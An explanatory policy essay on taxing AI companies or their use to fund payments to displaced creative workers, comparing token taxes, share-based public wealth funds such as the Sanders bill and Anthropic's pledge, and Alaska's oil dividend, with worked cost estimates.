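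Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2016) followed star inventors, those with the most influential patents, across countries from 1977 onwards. If a country raised its top income tax rate so that these inventors kept 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, it could expect to have about 10% fewer foreign stars but only about 0.3% fewer home-grown ones. Irwin and colleagues cite this study as evidence that innovative firms move to countries with lower taxes, but it concerns where individual inventors live and the tax on their personal incomes.

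Mukherjee, Singh and Žaldokas (2017) found that companies patented less and spent less on research after an American state raised its corporate tax. Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues (2022) studied American patents from the twentieth century and found that higher taxes reduced the number of inventions in a state, but not their average quality. Part of the fall came from inventors moving to other states and inventing there, so the loss to the country was smaller than the loss to the state.

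These findings are a good reason to be careful about taxing AI researchers' incomes or AI companies' profits in one country, but they are less relevant to a tax based on where customers live. Irwin and colleagues stress that a token tax would apply wherever people use the AI, no matter where the company is based or keeps its servers. If Spain taxed AI sold to Spanish customers, a company would owe the same amount whether it operated from Madrid or San Francisco. It could avoid the tax only by giving up its Spanish customers, which it would seldom do over a few per cent of revenue.

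Taxing the use of AI would also raise money in the countries where workers are displaced, including those without an AI industry. Many American technology companies book their European profits in Ireland, so a profit tax could raise far more there than in Spain, even though Spain has about nine times as many people and presumably many more displaced illustrators. EU countries already charge VAT on digital services according to where the customer lives, so they have much of the administrative system they would need to tax use.

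The bigger danger to such a tax may come from other governments. The United States threatened tariffs against countries with digital services taxes because most of the companies that pay those taxes are American. Canada repealed its tax in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act together, because the EU is harder to threaten than a single small state.

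A tax could slow AI progress by leaving AI companies with less money for research, or by reducing the use of AI. But a tax that sharply reduces AI use also shrinks its own base, as the Tax Policy Center points out. A tax to fund artists would therefore need a low rate, which would probably have little effect on progress.

Irwin and colleagues propose phasing in the tax only once AI companies' profits reach "transformative levels". The delay would protect young companies and let falling prices spread the benefits of AI. But illustrators and translators have already lost work, and would need another source of money while they waited.

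### The tax breaks that AI already gets

Supporters of an AI tax reply that governments already interfere with the market in AI's favour. Ramzanali describes American states that exempt data centre equipment from sales tax and reduce data centres' property taxes. Federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment as soon as they buy it. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The standard corporate tax rate is 21%, but Microsoft paid 2.4% and Amazon 1.4%.

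Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that the American system also subsidises borrowing to build data centres. Korinek and Lockwood note that the effective tax on such an investment can be negative. Suppose a profitable company borrows at 8% to buy $100 of equipment that lasts one year. Deducting the $100 immediately saves it $21 in tax, so it needs to borrow only $79. If the equipment earns $106.32, the company pays $22.33 in tax on that and keeps $83.99. It owes the lender $85.32, but deducting the interest cuts its tax by the $1.33 it is short. The company breaks even on a return of only 6.3%, despite borrowing at 8%. Without taxes, it would have lost $1.68.

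American law limits how much interest companies can deduct, and a company without profits has to wait to use these deductions, so they help Microsoft more than a new AI company. Even so, the example weakens the claim that any tax on AI equipment must cause waste, because a small compute tax could cancel a subsidy that already pushes companies to build too much. Ending the interest deduction for such equipment would do this more precisely, without having to define AI.

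Other critics focus on the treatment of workers. OnLabor describes the price of a token as a wage for machine labour, and this wage carries no payroll tax. An American client pays no payroll tax on a freelance illustrator's fee either, but the illustrator owes a self-employment tax of about 15% on most of her earnings and has to charge enough to cover it.

Some economists who accept these criticisms still oppose a special tax on AI. Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* quotes Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, who would reform capital taxation in general. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that AI will displace workers too quickly for governments to cope, and thinks existing taxes on income and consumption can deal with it. Either approach would avoid disputes about what counts as AI, but neither would reserve money for people who have lost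 their work.

Reducing existing tax breaks could also fund payments to displaced creative workers. One per cent of the $75 billion would be $750 million a year, enough to pay about 41,000 people at Ireland's rate. Some of these breaks have nothing to do with AI, and cutting those that reward research could slow invention, as the patent studies suggest. Cutting the subsidy for borrowing would be less risky, because it would mainly stop investments that would lose money without the subsidy.

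## Paying everyone a share of AI's gains, or paying artists

A government that raised money from AI could spend it on artists or on everyone. Generative AI also takes work from programmers and call-centre staff, and several American politicians and AI executives want to give the whole population a share of the industry's gains. Some would make AI companies hand over part of their stock.

### Whether creative workers have a special claim

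The strongest argument for singling out creative workers is that AI companies built their products from those workers' output. The American law professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *Sharing the Algorithm* that developers could not have made models this good using only works whose copyright had expired. They point to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 pirated books.

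But the companies also trained on programmers' code, volunteers' encyclopedia entries and ordinary people's posts. Bearer-Friend and Polcz say that developers harvested "our conversations, our faces, our voices" and that everyone has an equal claim to those. An illustrator could therefore ask for compensation for her copyrighted pictures, plus the same share as everyone else. There is a precedent for paying such a claim in company shares. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave a 23% stake in Clearview AI, a face recognition company, to people whose photos it had collected, whatever their occupation.

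Another argument is that AI hit creative workers early. In the years before the pandemic, about 2.4 million Americans had their main job in an arts occupation, according to census data. If a third of them lost all their work, national unemployment would rise by only about half a percentage point, which politicians could mistake for an ordinary slowdown.

This matters for plans that wait for widespread job losses. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has proposed an AI dividend that pays out only "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", as quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). If the test were national unemployment, illustrators could wait years for AI to displace workers in larger occupations. That is a good reason to help them sooner, but not to pay their profession permanently. Others, such as young graduates looking for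 a first office job, may be losing out just as early.

Culture also benefits people who never pay for it, but so does the work of nurses and teachers.

The main objection to an artists' payment is that it treats people with the same loss differently. Suppose an illustrator and a bookkeeper each earned $40,000 a year and lose half of it to AI. If only the illustrator gets a $12,000 annual payment, she has $32,000 and the bookkeeper has $20,000, and his taxes may help fund her payment. Dutch ministers made a similar argument when they abolished their artists' benefit.

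The state could instead pay people according to how much income they lost, whatever their occupation. One version is wage insurance, which would give all workers who take lower-paid jobs the kind of top-up that Trade Adjustment Assistance paid older workers. Both neighbours would qualify, though the illustrator might find it harder to document her earlier income. A payment to everyone needs no such proof, but it also goes to people who have lost nothing, so the same budget gives each person much less.

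### A tax paid in shares

Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that AI companies pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. If a company has 90 million shares and the rate is 10%, it issues another 10 million and gives them to the public. The company keeps its cash, so it can pay the tax even if it has never made a profit. The tax also reaches foreign investors, because their shares become a smaller part of the company too.

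The shares could go directly to individuals or into a public fund. Individuals could see their shares and perhaps sell them, but millions of small shareholders rarely influence a company. A fund could use its votes to press for safer or less discriminatory AI. Bearer-Friend and Polcz do not name a tax rate, but they do not want the public to have a controlling stake.

A company like Alphabet, which has large businesses outside AI, could give the public ordinary shares, which would also give it part of the search engine. Or the company could put its AI into a separate company and give the public part of that. The second method is more precise but easier to abuse, since the parent could charge the AI company an inflated rent for data centres and keep most of the profit. With ordinary shares, other investors would have the same reason as the public to stop such abuse.

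Shares also work as a kind of insurance. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that AI companies' high valuations rest on an expected transfer of wealth from workers to owners. If that happens, the public's shares gain value as people lose work. The insurance fails if competition keeps AI cheap, because an illustrator can lose her clients to a free model that earns nobody a profit.

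Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, took up the professors' framework, according to TaxProf Blog's *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), but Sanders wants 50% of the stock. The bill covers companies with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, including those that run data centres or make advanced robots, as PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* explains. Companies with other businesses would have to separate those from their AI business.

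Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and vote its shares. With half the votes, they could block the companies' decisions, so a president could gain influence over the companies by choosing the commissioners. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that a 5% annual dividend would give everyone in America more than $1,000. The money could also go to housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Congress has not passed the bill.

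James Talarico, who won a U.S. Senate seat in Texas in November 2026 (Elliott 2026, *Talarico Wins Texas Senate Race*), campaigned on an AI dividend. He said that if companies use people's "collective intellectual property, then we want our royalty checks" (Knight 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*). Knight describes the dividend as a share of AI companies' profits for ordinary people but gives no amount or method of collection, so its effect on founders and investors depends on details Talarico has yet to settle.

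Republicans are also interested. In June, senior officials began exploring government stakes in AI companies (Chen, 2026, *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*). Vice President JD Vance said that President Trump supported giving the public a stake but preferred "pre-distribution" to cash (Morales, 2026, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). Pre-distribution means giving people assets before the profits arrive, instead of taxing the profits later and sending people the money. *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (Diamant, 2026) reports that nearly seven in ten Americans support a compulsory transfer from AI companies.

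### What founders and investors would lose

Suppose a founder owns 20 million of the 100 million shares in a company worth $1 trillion. Under Sanders's bill the company issues another 100 million shares to the public fund. The founder now owns 10% instead of 20%, and her stake falls from $200 billion to $100 billion. The company has the same money to spend on research as before.

A one-time tax on existing shares cannot discourage investments already made. But the bill would also make companies give the fund half of any shares they issue later, including those for staff, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). To raise $10 billion from new investors, a company would have to issue about $20 billion of shares and give half to the fund. Its existing shareholders would gain only if the $10 billion added more than $20 billion to the company's value. They would lose money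 on a data centre that cost $10 billion and was worth $15 billion.

If the company paid for the same data centre from its profits, the fund, as half-owner, would bear half the cost and get half the benefit, so the project would still be worthwhile for the other shareholders. The rule on new shares would therefore do the most harm to young companies with no profits to spend.

New companies would also owe the tax once they grew large enough. Suppose investors can pay $10 million for a stake in a start-up, and the stake has a one-in-eight chance of being worth $100 million and will otherwise be worth nothing. On average it is worth $12.5 million, so they buy it. If the state takes half of the stake's value when the start-up succeeds, the stake is worth $6.25 million on average, which is less than its price, so they don't buy it.

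The $200 million threshold might also lead companies to stop growing or move abroad. If a company worth $5 billion had $199 million of AI revenue, one more sale of $1 million would cost its owners $2.5 billion. Congress could avoid this by raising the rate gradually with revenue, which Bearer-Friend and Polcz allow for. They think investment in AI is profitable enough to withstand the tax, but concede that any such prediction is speculative.

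Bearer-Friend and Polcz also expect owners to argue in court that the share tax is a taking of their property. If judges agreed, the government would have to pay market value for the shares, and the public would gain little. They cite a legal analysis suggesting that courts are more likely to find a taking when a charge serves a particular purpose rather than the general welfare. A share tax for artists alone might therefore be harder to defend than one that paid everyone.

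Most countries could not use this tax effectively because the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. Growiec and colleagues note in their survey of redistributive policies that a country behind the technological frontier loses AI income to foreign owners. Spain, for example, cannot easily make a Californian company issue shares to Spaniards, so it would have to tax the use of AI instead.

### Turning shares into yearly payments

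A fund can own trillions of dollars of shares and have little cash. Paying out 5% of Sanders's estimated $7 trillion each year would take $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. If the companies paid annual dividends of 0.5% of their value, the fund would receive $35 billion, enough for about $100 each.

The fund could sell shares to raise the rest. It would keep its value if share prices rose fast enough to make up for the shares it sold, but it would gradually lose voting power. If prices halved, a 5% payout would fall to about $515 a person. Sanders's office says the companies, not the government, would bear such losses, but people who relied on the payments would bear them too.

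Bearer-Friend and Polcz would keep the shares and let the fund borrow against them. If it borrowed the missing $315 billion every year at 5% interest, it would owe about $4 trillion after ten years. That debt would be manageable if the shares had doubled to $14 trillion, but if they had halved to $3.5 trillion, the fund would owe more than they were worth.

### What the heads of AI companies propose

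Hogg (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours a basic income funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or capital gains, as well as wage insurance and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reserves basic income, public wealth funds and shared company ownership for unprecedented unemployment, and is less certain about the right response in that case. Under that condition, illustrators displaced today would have to wait for this support, although Amodei thinks government action is already at least a year behind the technology.

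Amodei's shares give him an interest in which tax governments choose. Owners normally owe capital gains tax only when they sell, so a founder who kept his shares could postpone it for decades, whereas Sanders's tax would halve Amodei's stake at once. In January 2026, Amodei told billionaires that if they did not support a good tax they would get "a bad version designed by a mob" (Fortune, 2026). He has also warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, which suggests to investors how much his company's product might earn.

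Anthropic has since committed 5% of its own shares to a new fund, if stockholders approve, and its board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026) values the 5% at $75 billion to $100 billion, based on a reported company valuation of $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. The fund might make payments to "specific populations" and respond to job losses, so it could in principle support displaced creative workers.

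But Anthropic would own the fund, and nobody outside the company would have a right to the money. Rao (2026) notes in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund* that the pledge came as the company prepared to sell shares to the public and as opinion turned against AI.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed a public wealth fund in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Every year, large companies would give the fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land. Altman estimated that each of 250 million adults could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. After ten years the fund would own about 22% of each of these companies.

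TaxProf Blog reports that Altman described a new vision for a public AI fund in the weeks after Sanders's announcement. Altman's 2021 plan would raise far more money than a tax on AI companies alone, but it would tax OpenAI the same way as a supermarket chain of equal value. Altman has supported cash payments for years and helped fund the OpenResearch trial, so his interest in the idea is not only a response to Sanders.

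Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has promised one share of his rocket company SpaceX to every American child. Diamandis values the gift at about $10.5 billion, or $146 per child. The children could not sell the shares for several years.

| Proposal | What companies or owners give up | Who gets the money | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearer-Friend and Polcz | Newly issued shares, less than a controlling stake | The public, directly or through a fund | Academic proposal |
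| Sanders | 50% of AI companies' stock | Everyone in America | Bill introduced |
| Talarico | A share of profits, amount not set | Ordinary Americans | Campaign promise by a senator-elect |
| Bores | Token tax and shares in leading AI companies | Americans, once AI displaces enough workers | Policy memo |
| Amodei | Tax on relevant companies or on capital gains | Everyone, if AI permanently cuts demand for labour | Essay |
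| Altman, 2021 | 2.5% of large companies' value each year, plus a land tax | All adults | Essay |
| Anthropic's fund | 5% of its own shares, possibly more later | Anyone the company chooses | Needs stockholder approval |

### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has the longest-running American public fund that pays everyone. Its constitution reserves at least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals for the Permanent Fund. Diamandis reports that the first deposit was $734,000 and that the fund was worth $91.9 billion by June 2026. That is about $124,000 for each resident. A $1 trillion AI fund would hold about $2,900 for each American, and Sanders's $7 trillion fund about $20,600.

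Alaska built its fund over almost fifty years from oil on land the state mostly owned, so it did not have to take a half stake in any company. The yearly payment to residents is still modest. It was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off payment for energy costs, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,000 in 2025.

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether the dividend made Alaskans work less by comparing Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose labour markets had looked similar before the payments began in 1982. The dividend did not change the share of people with a job, but it raised the share working part-time by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that some people cut their hours while others found jobs because residents spent more in local shops.

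Alaska's payments of $1,000 or $2,000 a year can't show how people would respond to $12,000. The OpenResearch trial, which paid $12,000 a year, found a clearer fall in work. But its researchers could not measure the extra jobs that might appear if everyone in a region had more to spend, an effect included in Alaska's result.

The dividend has survived politically, but its size is not guaranteed. In 1999 about 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on state government. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Since 2018 the state has also used the fund's earnings for public services, so legislators argue each year about how much to pay residents.

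A payment to everyone is probably harder to abolish than one to artists, because more people would notice if it disappeared. Hundreds of thousands of Alaskans receive the state's dividend, while the Dutch artists' benefit had 2,300 recipients when ministers decided to end it. But a payment to everyone also costs more and competes with schools and hospitals for funding whenever money is short.

### How far the money would go

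A $1 trillion fund that paid out 4% a year would distribute $40 billion. That would give every American about $118, or 3.3 million people $12,000 each, the yearly rate in New York's artist scheme.

| Size of fund | Yearly payout at 4% | If everyone gets an equal share | People who could get $12,000 instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion, Anthropic's pledge at the lower valuation | $3 billion | $9 | 250,000 |
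| $1 trillion | $40 billion | $118 | 3.3 million |
| $7 trillion, Sanders's estimate | $280 billion | $824 | 23 million |
| $102 trillion | $4.1 trillion | $12,000 | 340 million |

The $40 billion from the $1 trillion fund could pay $12,000 to each of the 2.4 million people whose main job was in the arts, with about $11 billion left over. That count includes architects but leaves out translators and anyone who does creative work as a second job. Rugg and colleagues use a much broader definition, under which about 48 million American adults are artists. The same $40 billion would give each of them about $820, so even a payment limited to artists could be too small to live on if the law defined them broadly.

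A universal payment large enough to replace wages would need a much bigger AI industry. Americans earned $15.7 trillion in wages and benefits in 2025, Diamandis reports. A fund paying out 4% a year would need about $390 trillion to match that. If the public owned half of all AI companies and the companies paid out all their profits, they would have to earn about $31 trillion a year, roughly the output of the entire American economy. To give everyone $12,000 a year, they would have to earn about $8.2 trillion, around twice the current profits of all American corporations.

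If AI took over paid work, AI companies' profits would rise, but only part of the lost wages would reach the public. Suppose AI replaced half of what workers earn, or $7.85 trillion, and AI companies kept half of that as profit after paying for chips and electricity. A public fund that owned half the companies' shares would receive about $2 trillion, or $5,800 a person. The payments would equal a quarter of the lost wages, although cheaper goods and services might make up some of the difference.

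A fund could make both kinds of payment. If Sanders's fund paid out $350 billion a year and reserved a tenth for displaced workers of any occupation, it could give 2.9 million of them $12,000 each. Everyone's equal share would fall from about $1,030 to $926.
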